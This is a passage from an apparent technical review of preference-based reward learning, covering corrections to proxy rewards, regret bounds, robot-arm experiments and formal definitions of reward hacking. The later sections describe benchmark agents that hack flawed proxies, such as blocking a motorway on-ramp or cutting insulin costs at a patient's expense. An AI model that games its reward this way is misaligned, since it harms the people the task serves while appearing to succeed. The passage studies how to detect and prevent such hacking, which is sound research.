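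More labels can't help in problem B, because no comparison ever includes action 3. The proxy reward for that action is too low, and a procedure that tests only the agent's current top-ranked action finds overestimated rewards far more easily than underestimated ones.

### A theorem about regret

To escape from a case like problem B, the full algorithm of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues has an exploration rule, and a theorem limits how much true return the algorithm loses while it learns. The theorem adapts a result by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, who studied learning from comparisons without a proxy. In each round, the learner runs two policies and receives one answer about which trajectory is better. The regret after T rounds is the total shortfall in true return, averaged over the two policies:

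$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( J(\pi^*) - \frac{J(\pi_t^1) + J(\pi_t^2)}{2} \right)$$

Here J(π) is the expected true return of policy π, π\* is the best policy, and the other two are the policies the learner runs in round t.

The theorem assumes that a trajectory's true return is linear in known features. The features of a trajectory τ form a vector φ(τ) of d numbers, such as how often each action occurs in each state, and the return is a weighted sum of these numbers with unknown weights w. The theorem also assumes that the lengths of the vectors φ(τ) and w never exceed known limits B and W, and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

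The algorithm keeps a set of policies that could still be the best, given the answers so far. It also estimates the uncertainty about the difference between any two policies, which depends on how much their average features differ in directions that earlier comparisons haven't covered. If the agent's policy and the reference policy are both in the set, and the uncertainty about their difference is more than 1/C₁ of the largest uncertainty for any pair in the set, the algorithm compares them. Otherwise it compares the pair with the largest uncertainty. The constant C₁ is at least 1, and larger values let the algorithm use the reference policy more often.

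If the algorithm knows how actions change the state, then with high probability

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \tilde{O}\Big( C_1 \sqrt{dT}\,\big[ (\kappa + BW)\sqrt{d} + W\kappa\sqrt{\lambda} \big] \Big)$$

where κ is large when the preference curve becomes very flat at large margins, λ is a small regularisation constant, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The regret grows roughly with √T, so running 100 times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. A second theorem covers unknown dynamics and adds terms that increase with the number of states and actions.

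The bound matches the one Pacchiano and colleagues proved, except for the factor C₁. It therefore shows that comparisons with a reference policy worsen the rate of learning by at most a constant factor, but it doesn't show that they improve it. The bound doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy. When C₁ = 1, the rule always chooses a pair with the greatest uncertainty, and the reference policy has no special role.

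Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the theorem on three randomly generated problems with 6 states, 3 actions and 4 steps per attempt. They added bonuses to the true reward to create proxies whose best policies ranked between the 12th and 19th percentiles in true return, below the reference policy at the 40th. They ran tests of 50,000 rounds with C₁ set to 1, 2 or 5, and regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half of every test.

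For this check, they set the algorithm to rule out policies much more readily than the theorem allows, because an overly conservative setting would never rule out any. The best policy stayed in the set throughout, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this at the setting they used. They acknowledge that the check doesn't verify the theorem's constants, which are enormous. With C₁ = 1 and the values from this test, the full formula bounds total regret at about 80 million after 50,000 rounds. Returns in these problems can't differ by more than 12, so even the worst possible learner would have a total regret of at most 600,000.

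The main experiments set C₁ to 0, which switches off the exploration rule, because finding every policy that could still be the best is intractable with neural-network rewards. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the lockdown, insulin, traffic and tomato results. No similar bound could cover them either, because if the reference policy falls short of the best policy by Δ, running it in every round adds at least Δ/2 to the regret each time, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. This hardly matters in a simulator, where only the final policy counts, but with real patients every run of a mediocre reference policy would mean worse treatment. A separate guarantee, which rests on different assumptions, still applies with the exploration rule switched off and ensures that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy.

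### How good the reference policy has to be

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a neural network with random weights as the reference policy, and the method's performance was largely unchanged. They conclude that how well the reference policy performs matters less than which states and actions it covers relative to the agent's policy. If so, a designer without demonstrations or an older controller could still use the method.

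A random reference policy works only if it sometimes does better than the exploit. If the reference action in problem A had been even worse than action 1, the person would have preferred action 1, as the proxy did, and the agent would have kept taking it. The guarantee relative to the reference policy is also weak when that policy acts at random. The benchmark's proxies produce very bad behaviour, which a weak reference policy can beat more easily. A proxy that leads to mediocre behaviour would be a harder test.

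Seeking out unfamiliar behaviour was generally not a substitute for the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested two versions of a from-scratch learner, one with PEBBLE's opening phase and one with a bonus for visiting states whose reward was uncertain. Only the version with the bonus matched the early results of their own method, and only in traffic. They suggest that in problems such as insulin dosing, most unfamiliar behaviour is bad, so seeing more of it teaches the learner little about good treatment.

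To test whether their loss alone explained the results, they also added it to two other methods that learn a correction. The first compared the agent's behaviours only with each other. The second compared them with the reference policy's behaviours, but also penalised the agent for behaving differently from that policy. Both needed more comparisons than the full method in every environment except traffic. The penalty may have hurt because an agent that stays close to the reference policy doesn't expose the proxy's remaining errors.

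### Adding comparisons within one policy

In another test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used half of each batch to compare the current policy's trajectories with each other. Performance was worse early on in the tomato grid and the lockdown problem, and it fell in later rounds in insulin dosing. In the lockdown problem, however, the mixed batches eventually did better than batches containing only comparisons with the reference policy. The worse early performance may come from having half as many comparisons with the reference policy, rather than from any harm done by the new pairs.

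The late gain makes sense given how much each answer reveals. Once the agent is clearly better than the reference policy, people nearly always choose the agent's trajectory. At a margin of 5, the Bradley-Terry model gives that choice a probability of 99.3%, and the answer carries about 0.06 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for an even choice. Two attempts by the same policy are closer in quality, so the answer is harder to predict. A sensible schedule might start with comparisons against the reference policy to remove the proxy's worst errors, then move to within-policy comparisons as the answers become predictable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave how to combine the two kinds of comparison to future work.

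## Corrections against reward models learned from scratch on robot tasks

The main evidence that a correction needs fewer labels than a reward learned from scratch comes from Cao and colleagues' experiments on eight simulated robot tasks. In four, a robot arm presses a button, sweeps a puck into a hole, opens a door or unlocks one, and the agent gets exact readings of every position. In two more arm tasks, the agent sees only camera images. In the last two, a two-legged and a four-legged robot learn to walk. The from-scratch baseline is PEBBLE. Each method trains on each task with ten different random seeds. A script supplies the labels by always picking the segment with the higher true reward, so the labels are wrong only in tests that add errors on purpose.

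The experiments use three kinds of proxy:

- **Handwritten.** On the arm tasks with exact readings, the proxy is minus the distance from the object to its goal, minus the distance from the gripper to the object. For the walking robots, it penalises a torso that isn't upright.
- **Written by GPT-5.** The model received a description of the task and of the robot's states and actions. Cao and colleagues generated five candidates and kept the "best-executing" one. If that means the candidate that produced the best behaviour, the choice used information about the true reward that PEBBLE never had.
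- **Learned from demonstrations.** A method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward that tells demonstrations apart from the agent's own behaviour. It used 50 demonstrations, or 100 for the camera tasks. Somebody has to supply these, and a count of preference labels leaves that cost out.

Scores are success rates for the arm tasks and true returns for the walking tasks, averaged over the middle half of the runs. With ten runs, a method can fail completely in two and still score 100%. The summary chart for the arm tasks compares the methods at the point when one first reaches full success in eight of its ten runs. This shows which method learns fastest, but a slower method may reach the same level later.

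### Results by kind of proxy

On the arm tasks with exact readings, corrections to all three proxies beat PEBBLE. GPT-5's proxy led to the highest success rate and the fastest learning, and the handwritten proxy also did well. The proxy learned from demonstrations did slightly worse. Cao and colleagues suggest that this proxy limited exploration by holding the arm to the demonstrated paths.

The proxies ranked differently on the other tasks. On the walking task, the agent learned more slowly with GPT-5's proxy than with the handwritten one. On the four-legged robot, the demonstration proxy gave a higher return, but the return varied more between runs. With camera images, the agent using the demonstration proxy did best and almost matched one trained on the true reward.

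The image encoder partly explains the camera result. Training on demonstrations also produces an encoder, and only the demonstration variant started with it. In the first version of their paper, Cao and colleagues gave the same encoder to every method. PEBBLE still did poorly, especially at sweeping the puck, while the corrected handwritten proxies improved and overtook the demonstration proxy. The encoder therefore explains much of the ranking among the proxies, but not the gap between corrections and PEBBLE.

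### Fewer labels

The first version of the paper also gives detailed results for smaller label budgets, with five runs per setting. It tests the two distances in the handwritten proxy separately and together. The table shows success rates in percent after a million training steps.

| Task and total labels | PEBBLE | Both distances | Object to goal | Gripper to object | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
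| Button-press, 5,000 | 93.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 71.3 |
| Button-press, 2,000 | 85.3 | 98.0 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 76.3 |
| Button-press, 1,000 | 59.0 | 97.3 | 83.5 | 96.0 | 45.6 |
| Sweep-into, 5,000 | 38.0 | 96.0 | 62.5 | 94.3 | 79.3 |

When the proxy includes both the gripper's distance from the object and the object's distance from the goal, the success rate on Button-press barely changes as the labels fall from 5,000 to 1,000, while PEBBLE's drops by more than a third. A proxy with only the gripper's distance does nearly as well. One with only the object's distance does worse when labels are scarce or the task is harder, because it gives the arm no guidance until the arm has touched the object. Cao and colleagues conclude that a useful proxy should reward the first step of the task, and that preferences can supply the rest.

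Correcting a proxy doesn't always work better than learning a reward model from scratch. On Button-press, correcting the demonstration proxy did worse than PEBBLE at all three budgets. In the revised paper, which used twice as many runs and the full number of labels, it beat PEBBLE overall. So when labels are few and the proxy is doubtful, correcting the proxy may not be better than ignoring it.

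PEBBLE's success rate depended more on when the labels arrived than on how many there were. It was 54.6% with batches of 50 labels every 20,000 steps (2,500 in total) and 85.3% with batches of 10 every 5,000 steps (2,000 in total). During a long gap between batches, the agent keeps training on an outdated reward and may learn to exploit that reward's errors. With both distances as the proxy and a learned correction, the agent reached 100% despite the long gaps, probably because the proxy stays useful while the correction is out of date.

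### Wrong labels

To test the effect of labeling mistakes, Cao and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels on Button-press. With 10% flipped, learning from scratch with MRN reached a success rate of 16.0%, and the corrected handwritten proxy reached 98.8%. With 15% flipped, the rates were 2.3% and 46.0%. MRN, a 2022 method, also tunes the reward model by its effect on the agent's value estimates, so these results don't measure how PEBBLE would perform.

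The fall from 98.8% to 46.0% is larger than expected from the loss of information alone. A label carries at most 0.53 bits if it is wrong 10% of the time and at most 0.39 bits if it is wrong 15% of the time, so the extra errors remove about as much information as discarding a quarter of the labels. Yet in the tests with fewer labels, performance with the same kind of proxy barely fell when the number of labels was cut by four fifths. The larger fall with noisier labels probably occurs because the network fits individual mistakes instead of averaging them out.

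In the first version of the paper, Cao and colleagues were less optimistic, writing that their method could not fully deal with mistaken labels. With PEBBLE as the base method and 10% of labels flipped on the same task, average success was 18.4% from scratch and 33.4% with both distances as the proxy. Even an agent trained on the true reward scored only 91.4%, so these averages seem to cover the whole of training and aren't directly comparable with the later figures. But the gap between 33% and 99% is large enough that the protection against wrong labels may depend heavily on the base method.

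The first version also tested a milder kind of error, in which the script chose between segments at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities. PEBBLE averaged 75.1%, the proxy with both distances 86.4% and the demonstration proxy 69.4%. These errors occur mostly when two segments have similar total true rewards, which is rare when the true reward can reach 10 per step. An average difference of 0.1 per step over 50 steps adds up to 5, and with that gap the script almost never picks the worse segment. People can also misjudge pairs whose true rewards differ widely, so the flipped labels are the more demanding test.

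### Correcting a learned reward or fine-tuning it

On the Button-press task, Cao and colleagues compared fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations with freezing that same reward and learning a correction to it. Fine-tuning stalled at a success rate of about 20%, while learning a correction reached 100%.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference using gradient norms, which measure how strongly the loss drives changes in the network's weights. The first stage uses a loss that separates demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, and the second uses the preference loss. The two losses produce different gradients, so the training signal changes abruptly at the switch, and they argue that this destabilises the network. A correction avoids the problem because its weights are trained only on the preference loss.

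Fine-tuning did much worse than PEBBLE, which ignores the demonstrations and reached 93.6% on this task with 5,000 labels in the first version's tests. Something about the switch seems to damage the network. Cao and colleagues also point out that the demonstrations cover different situations from those the agent meets, but this can't explain the gap, because the frozen proxy has the same weakness and the correction overcame it.

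The change in gradient norms may plausibly have caused the failure, but observing it doesn't prove that it did. Lowering the learning rate at the switch, or gradually blending one loss into the other, would test this directly. If fine-tuning then recovered, the case for a separate correction would rest on convenience, at least for proxies that are neural networks. The comparison also covers only one task.

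### What the proxy contributes

The handwritten proxy is strong even without correction. In the first version of their paper, Cao and colleagues trained agents on the uncorrected proxies and found that the sum of both distances was enough to do well on most of the arm tasks. They called this sum comparable to the true reward and left it out of their discussion of how to choose a proxy. The revised paper uses the same sum as its handwritten proxy, so part of the method's lead over PEBBLE comes from starting with a reward that already works well on most of these tasks.

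Tasks where the proxy alone fails give better evidence for the correction. On Door-unlock, no proxy alone exceeded a 60% success rate, and adding a correction raised it to 100%. On the camera tasks, the corrected versions did far better than the handwritten proxies alone, which had success rates of almost 0% because they use the object's starting position and cannot track it once it moves.

The design doesn't help without a proxy to correct, since the method performed worse than PEBBLE when the proxy was set to zero. An agent trained only on a negated proxy learned nothing, but one trained on the corrected reward still reached 100% on one task. On Door-unlock, the agent with the negated proxy learned more slowly than PEBBLE.

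The negated proxy is easier to correct than it sounds, because the network takes the proxy's value as an input and mainly has to learn that lower is better. There is no such shortcut when a proxy leaves something out or rewards an exploit. The method did much worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran it on proxies that lead to reward hacking.

### Volunteers and a real robot

In the study with five volunteers and 400 comparisons, the arm had to open a window, and the proxy was the object's distance from its goal. The arm performed better with the corrected reward than with PEBBLE.

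However, the screen showed each segment's total reward above the animations. The volunteers were meant to avoid answering "equal" and could use the totals when they were unsure, so some answers may simply match those the script would have given. Cao and colleagues defend the display with examples in which most people chose the segment with the lower total, which shows that people didn't always follow the totals. But we still can't tell how the two methods would compare if people judged the segments without seeing the totals.

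For the real-robot test, Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation, using preference labels generated by a script, and then ran them on a Franka Panda arm. Nobody gave preferences about the real robot's behaviour, so the test shows whether policies trained in simulation also work on hardware. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE | Corrected proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
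| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3 | 45.0 |
| Reach | 100,000 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Push | 400,000 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Push | 600,000 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Push | 800,000 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Pick-and-Reach | 600,000 | 0.0 | 85.0 |
| Pick-and-Reach | 800,000 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The revised paper states that each rate comes from 100 episodes, but two of these rates, 33.3% and 41.6%, don't match any whole number of successes out of 100. The first version describes three seeds with 20 episodes each, for a total of 60. Out of 60 episodes, 20 successes give 33.3% and 25 give 41.67%, which truncates to 41.6%. Every other rate in the table also matches a whole number of successes out of 60, so the results probably date from the first version and the stated number of episodes is wrong.

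The final differences on Reach and Push are each three episodes out of 60. The large effect is on Pick-and-Reach, where PEBBLE never succeeded. The proxy there is the gripper's distance from the object, and one of the two terms in the true reward also depends on this distance. The proxy therefore rewarded the agent for approaching the object from the start, while PEBBLE had to learn this from labels.

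### Newer ways of learning from scratch

Besides PEBBLE, which dates from 2021, Cao and colleagues added corrections to two methods from 2022, MRN and SURF. SURF labels some pairs automatically and crops segments to get more training data. Both 2022 methods learned faster with a proxy, in one case with only 100 labels on Button-press. These tests show that a correction can improve several from-scratch methods, but the methods are all several years old.

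More recent methods need fewer labels without any proxy. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, start from the fact that ordinary cross-entropy never stops rewarding a larger margin between the chosen and the rejected segment. With few labels, the reward model becomes overconfident about the pairs it has seen. Their method trains it to predict each choice with probability 1 − ε instead of 1, which makes the loss lowest at a finite margin:

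$$R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected}) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The margin is 2.2 with ε = 0.1 and 4.6 with ε = 0.01. The method also estimates the value of actions using only actions the agent has already tried, and keeps the policy close to those with high values under this cautious estimate. On a running task, the method overestimated values by 7%, compared with 25% for MRN and 32% for SURF.

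Bai and colleagues tested the method on three locomotion and three arm tasks, using 100 to 4,000 labels. PEBBLE averaged 0.53 of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, MRN 0.70 and STAR 0.94. On the arm tasks, STAR scored 1.00. In their ablations, however, its success rate was only 65.0% for opening a window and 81.2% for sweeping the puck, so either the agent trained on the true reward also fell short of 100% or the two sets of figures come from different points in training.

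*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the coverage of preference data. A reward model is reliable on behaviour similar to what people have compared and unreliable elsewhere. Its errors do most harm on behaviour just beyond the current policy, where the next update will take the agent. The method sends the agent to explore undersampled regions near the current policy, then asks for comparisons on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. Zhu, Liu and colleagues report that it makes better use of both labels and training steps than their baselines.

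No one seems to have published a direct comparison between these newer methods and a correction. Bai and colleagues compare their method with PEBBLE, SURF and MRN on the tasks where it learns online, and Cao and colleagues compare theirs with the same three. Both groups' methods outperformed MRN on Button-press with 100 labels, but their set-ups differ too much to rank the two methods. STAR's lead over PEBBLE still suggests that better training could achieve some of what a correction does, without the risk of a bad proxy.

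The approaches could also be combined. Proximal policy exploration changes which behaviours people compare, so it should work with a correction without changes. STAR's margin limit would need more care. If the proxy already favours the right segment by a margin of 10, ordinary cross-entropy would leave that margin almost unchanged. With ε = 0.1, however, STAR's loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, so training would push the correction to cancel most of the proxy's margin, even though the proxy favours the right segment.

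### When proxy data reduces the labels needed

The robot experiments show that some proxies reduce the number of labels needed and others don't, but they give no general rule for when a proxy will help. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) prove a general result for a different setting, in which a language model learns from plentiful proxy feedback and a small amount of expert data, as might be available in medicine or law. The aim is to learn the true policy, which is how the expert would respond to each prompt. The proxy policy is the one learned from the proxy feedback.

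The first of their conditions links the two policies. Write π(x) for the probabilities that a policy assigns to the possible responses to prompt x, and d for a distance between two such sets of probabilities. For some constant L and every pair of prompts,

$$d\big(\pi_{\text{true}}(x_1),\, \pi_{\text{true}}(x_2)\big) \le L\; d\big(\pi_{\text{proxy}}(x_1),\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}(x_2)\big)$$

If the proxy policy responds identically to two prompts, the right-hand side is zero, so the true policy must also respond identically to them. The proxy's responses may be wrong, but they must differ between any two prompts for which the true policy's responses differ.

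Zhu, de Souza and colleagues also require that every way of responding in the true policy appears somewhere in the proxy policy, even if for the wrong prompts. Finally, they require that a small number D of coordinates can describe all the proxy policy's ways of responding, with nearby coordinates corresponding to similar responses.

Suppose a trainee doctor always swaps two drugs, prescribing each where an expert would prescribe the other. The trainee's records meet the first two conditions because they separate the patients correctly and include both treatments. A few expert prescriptions are then enough to reveal the swap. The records would fail the first condition if the trainee gave everyone the same drug, since they wouldn't show which patients differ. They would fail the second if the trainee never prescribed a third drug that the expert sometimes uses.

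When the conditions hold, the model can learn the D coordinates from the proxy data and needs the expert data only to learn how to map the proxy's coordinates to the right ones. This can greatly reduce the amount of expert data needed, because the number of examples required to learn a smooth function grows very quickly with the number of inputs. As a rough guide, covering each input at ten levels takes 10^D examples, which is 100 for two inputs and 10 billion for ten.

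The theorem doesn't apply directly to corrections, which add a learned term to a fixed reward instead of learning from two sets of data. A similar condition for rewards would be that steps with equal proxy reward also have equal true reward. A negated proxy meets this condition whenever the original does, which is consistent with the negated proxy's success on one of the robot tasks. The car's proxy violates it because taking a bend recklessly and taking it carefully both score 0. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a correction to such a proxy may still save labels. The correction can learn to distinguish the two ways of driving because it also takes the car's speed as an input, but only from comparisons in which the speed differs.

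## What corrections do to reward hacking

On the robot tasks, a poor proxy mostly made the arm learn slowly or stall. Reward hacking is worse, because the agent's true return falls while its proxy return rises. To tell whether a correction has stopped it, we need a way to distinguish hacking from mediocre performance. The two formal definitions in use differ widely on where one ends and the other begins.

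### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look at how two reward functions rank policies. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

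Switching from π to π′ then looks like progress on the proxy but makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic, worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another on the proxy is worth at least as much to the owner.

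That changes if the robot may act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and doing nothing else earns 0.5 on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, among all randomised policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return.

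A correction fitted to a limited number of comparisons won't reproduce the true ranking of every policy, so a corrected reward is almost always still hackable by this standard. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable for underrating excellent behaviour, even if no training run would find that behaviour. They also point out that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking.

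Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, judge a proxy by the behaviour its designer had in mind. They start from a known base policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the reference policy in the 2025 conference version. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{r_{\text{proxy}} - \mu_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} \cdot \frac{r_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right] = r > 0$$

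Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true return than the reference policy.

In traffic control, a sensible proxy can meet the first condition and still lead to hacking. Suppose human drivers spend half their time in free-flowing traffic, where the proxy (mean speed) and the true reward are both 1, and half in congestion, where both are 0. The correlation is then 1. But if autonomous cars block the on-ramp, the proxy rises to 2 while the true reward drops to −10. Human drivers never do this, so it doesn't affect the correlation, but an agent that maximises speed will do it all the time.

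Under this definition, the negated proxy that Cao and colleagues tried on robot arms probably isn't a proxy, because negating a reward reverses its correlation with the true reward. An agent that fails with it has a bad reward but isn't reward hacking. The definition is also lenient. An agent far below the best possible return isn't hacking as long as its return matches the reference policy's, which is easier when the reference policy is worse.

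### Four problems with exploitable proxies

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a benchmark that comes mostly from 2022 work on reward hacking by Pan and colleagues. Three of its four problems run in realistic simulators, and the fourth is a toy problem.

| Problem | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Health, the economy and political cost | Omits the political cost | Keep strict lockdowns even when few people are infected |
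| Insulin dosing | Health risk to a patient with type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of insulin and hospital visits first | Save money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | Short commutes | Rewards mean speed | Block the on-ramp |
| Tomato grid | Each tomato watered for the first time | Also rewards standing on the sprinkler square | Stand on the sprinkler square |

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how bad the hacks are. The table below gives the median true return over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. Their grid layout and some of their reference policies differ from those of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, so the numbers are only a rough guide to the later experiments.

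| Problem | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Traffic | −2.3 | −57.4 | −0.9 |
| Tomato grid | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.5 |

In the traffic problem, training on the proxy lowers the true reward by about 40 times as much as training on the true reward raises it. In the lockdown problem, the loss is less than twice the gain.

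Whether a hack appears also depends on the policy's initial weights. In the three realistic problems, each new policy starts with the reference policy's weights. In the tomato grid, it starts with random weights, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw no reward hacking when it started with the reference policy's weights, even with the uncorrected proxy. That proxy still gave more reward for the sprinkler than for the tomatoes, but an agent that could already water a few tomatoes didn't switch to the sprinkler.

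### Staying close to the reference policy instead

A designer can also leave the proxy alone and penalise the agent for straying from the reference policy, which needs no preference labels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on what this achieves. Let Δ be the agent's gain over the reference policy in average reward per step. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

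where χ² measures how far the agent's mix of states and actions departs from the reference policy's. In the traffic example, an agent that always keeps traffic flowing drops the congested half of what human drivers do and doubles the other half, which makes χ² equal to 1. It gains one standard deviation on the proxy. With r = 1, the bound promises a true gain of one standard deviation, and with r = 0.8 it promises half of one. An agent that blocks the ramp does something the human drivers never do, so χ² is infinite and the bound promises nothing.

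The penalty works well when the reference policy is decent. With the best settings, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward, it recovered about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing. It recovered only 21% in the lockdown problem, because the best policy there behaves quite differently from past governments and the penalty keeps the agent close to what those governments did. A correction is most useful when the best policy is this different from the reference policy.

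Combinations of a correction and a penalty did worse than a correction alone in the tests described below, although in theory the two should help each other. Suppose the agent gains one standard deviation on the reward it trains on, with χ² = 4. At r = 0.8, the bound guarantees no gain in true reward, but if a correction raised r to 0.95, the bound would guarantee a gain of 0.4 standard deviations.

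### The methods in the comparison

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare their method, preference-based reward repair, with five others. Those five all train policies with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience.

| Method | Reward | Behaviours compared | Penalty for leaving the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised proxy | Proxy, unchanged | None | Yes |
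| From scratch | Learned | Pairs on which five reward models disagree most | No |
| From scratch, penalised | Learned | Agent against reference policy | Yes |
| Bounded correction | Proxy plus a correction with a tanh | The agent's own, where three corrections disagree most | No |
| Correction, penalised | Proxy plus a correction | Agent against reference policy | Yes |
| Reward repair | Proxy plus a correction with no hard limit | Agent against reference policy | No |

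The bounded correction is their version of the method of Cao and colleagues. They helped some baselines by letting the from-scratch learner choose pairs that include the reference policy's trajectories, and by giving the penalised methods the type and strength of penalty that produced the highest true return. They also tried moving the penalty's anchor each round to the previous round's policy, so that the agent could gradually move away from a weak reference policy, but this brought no substantial improvement.

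### Results over three and nine runs

In the main experiment, with three runs per method, reward repair was well ahead of every other method in lockdowns, insulin dosing and the tomato grid after two updates of the correction. In traffic it only matched the from-scratch learner. Two updates took 722 labels each in traffic and the tomato grid, 3,042 in insulin dosing and 12,482 in lockdowns. By the end, reward repair had matched or beaten every baseline and had beaten the reference policy in all four problems.

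The baselines were also less steady. Some eventually caught up, but as labels came in, their true return was good in some rounds and terrible in others. This makes them hard to use, because a designer who can't see the true return wouldn't know when to stop.

Because three runs are few, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran each of the five methods that use labels six more times. These extra runs had fewer rounds, except in the grid. Over the nine runs, reward repair was significantly better than every baseline in at least one round in lockdowns, insulin dosing and the grid, but not in traffic. No baseline was significantly better than reward repair in any problem once labelling had begun.

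From the second round onwards, reward repair's average was at least as high as every baseline's in every round of every problem. This consistency is more convincing than a lead in a single round. So in traffic, reward repair is probably no worse than learning from scratch, but the evidence that it is better is weak.

The scoring can hide severe failures. The main charts use a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1, and any score below −1 is raised to −1. By Laidlaw and colleagues' figures, the policy that blocks the ramp would score about −41. If one run in three did that and the other two scored 1, the average would be −13, but the chart would show 0.33. An appendix plots the returns without this cutoff. The nine-run analysis drops the two best and two worst runs and averages the middle five, so a method could hack its reward in two of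 the nine runs without lowering its score. This is a sensible way to compare learning speed, but it leaves out the two worst runs, which would matter most to a hospital.

### Three ways to fail at watering tomatoes

The tomato grid is simple enough to show why the other approaches fail. It has nine tomatoes, each attempt lasts 100 steps, and the reference policy waters three tomatoes on the left.

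After 1,800 comparisons, the from-scratch learner had seen many pairs in which the attempt with more visits to tomato squares won. It learned to reward every visit instead of only the first. The agent trained on this reward went to one tomato and stayed there. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for each step on a tomato square. An agent that gets to the nearest tomato after five steps and stays collects about 95, and walking on to the other eight would only use up steps. An agent that waters one tomato does worse than the reference policy, so this is much the same failure as reward hacking on a handwritten proxy. With more comparisons, performance recovered in later rounds and then fell again.

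With the bounded correction, the agent never got beyond the three tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, because it had gone nowhere else in the attempts that were compared. The corrected reward may well have been unhackable, in Skalse and colleagues' sense, relative to the few policies the agent had tried.

Comparing the agent with the reference policy solves that problem. But with ordinary cross-entropy, the agent follows the reference policy to the three tomatoes on the left and ignores those on the right. The penalties in reward repair's loss prevent this.

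A reward can have any of these failures and still fit the labels well. A reward for every visit, or for the left-hand route, can explain nearly all the choices made so far, and the error appears only when an agent maximises that reward.

### Longer training

McKinney and colleagues (2023) found that a reward learned alongside one agent can fail to train a new agent from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore froze their corrected rewards and trained new policies on them. In the traffic, lockdown and insulin-dosing tasks, these policies came close to the best achievable return.

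Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then kept training. In the lockdown problem the policy improved further, and in traffic it did at least as well as before. In insulin dosing, training for substantially longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

The corrected insulin reward is therefore safe only up to a certain level of optimisation. Each round of the repair used 150 training iterations, and comparisons could reveal only the exploits that an agent found within that time. An agent that trains for longer, or with a better algorithm, may find others. A designer could train for longer in every round, so that the exploits appear while people are still comparing behaviours, but each round would then need more compute. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shortened training to save time, after checking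 that agents still hacked the original proxies.

### Noisier labels

To test noisier labels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divided the difference in true return by a temperature T before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. Setting T = 2 halves the difference, so if the simulated person would label a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1, they now do so only 75% of the time. In the tomato grid, raising T from 1 to 1.1 did not affect performance, but raising it to 2 hurt performance.

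Some loss is inevitable because a label that is right 75% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information. The agent would need nearly three times as many of these labels to learn as much as it would from labels that are right 90% of the time. The test kept the number of labels the same, so it doesn't show whether collecting more would make up for the noise.

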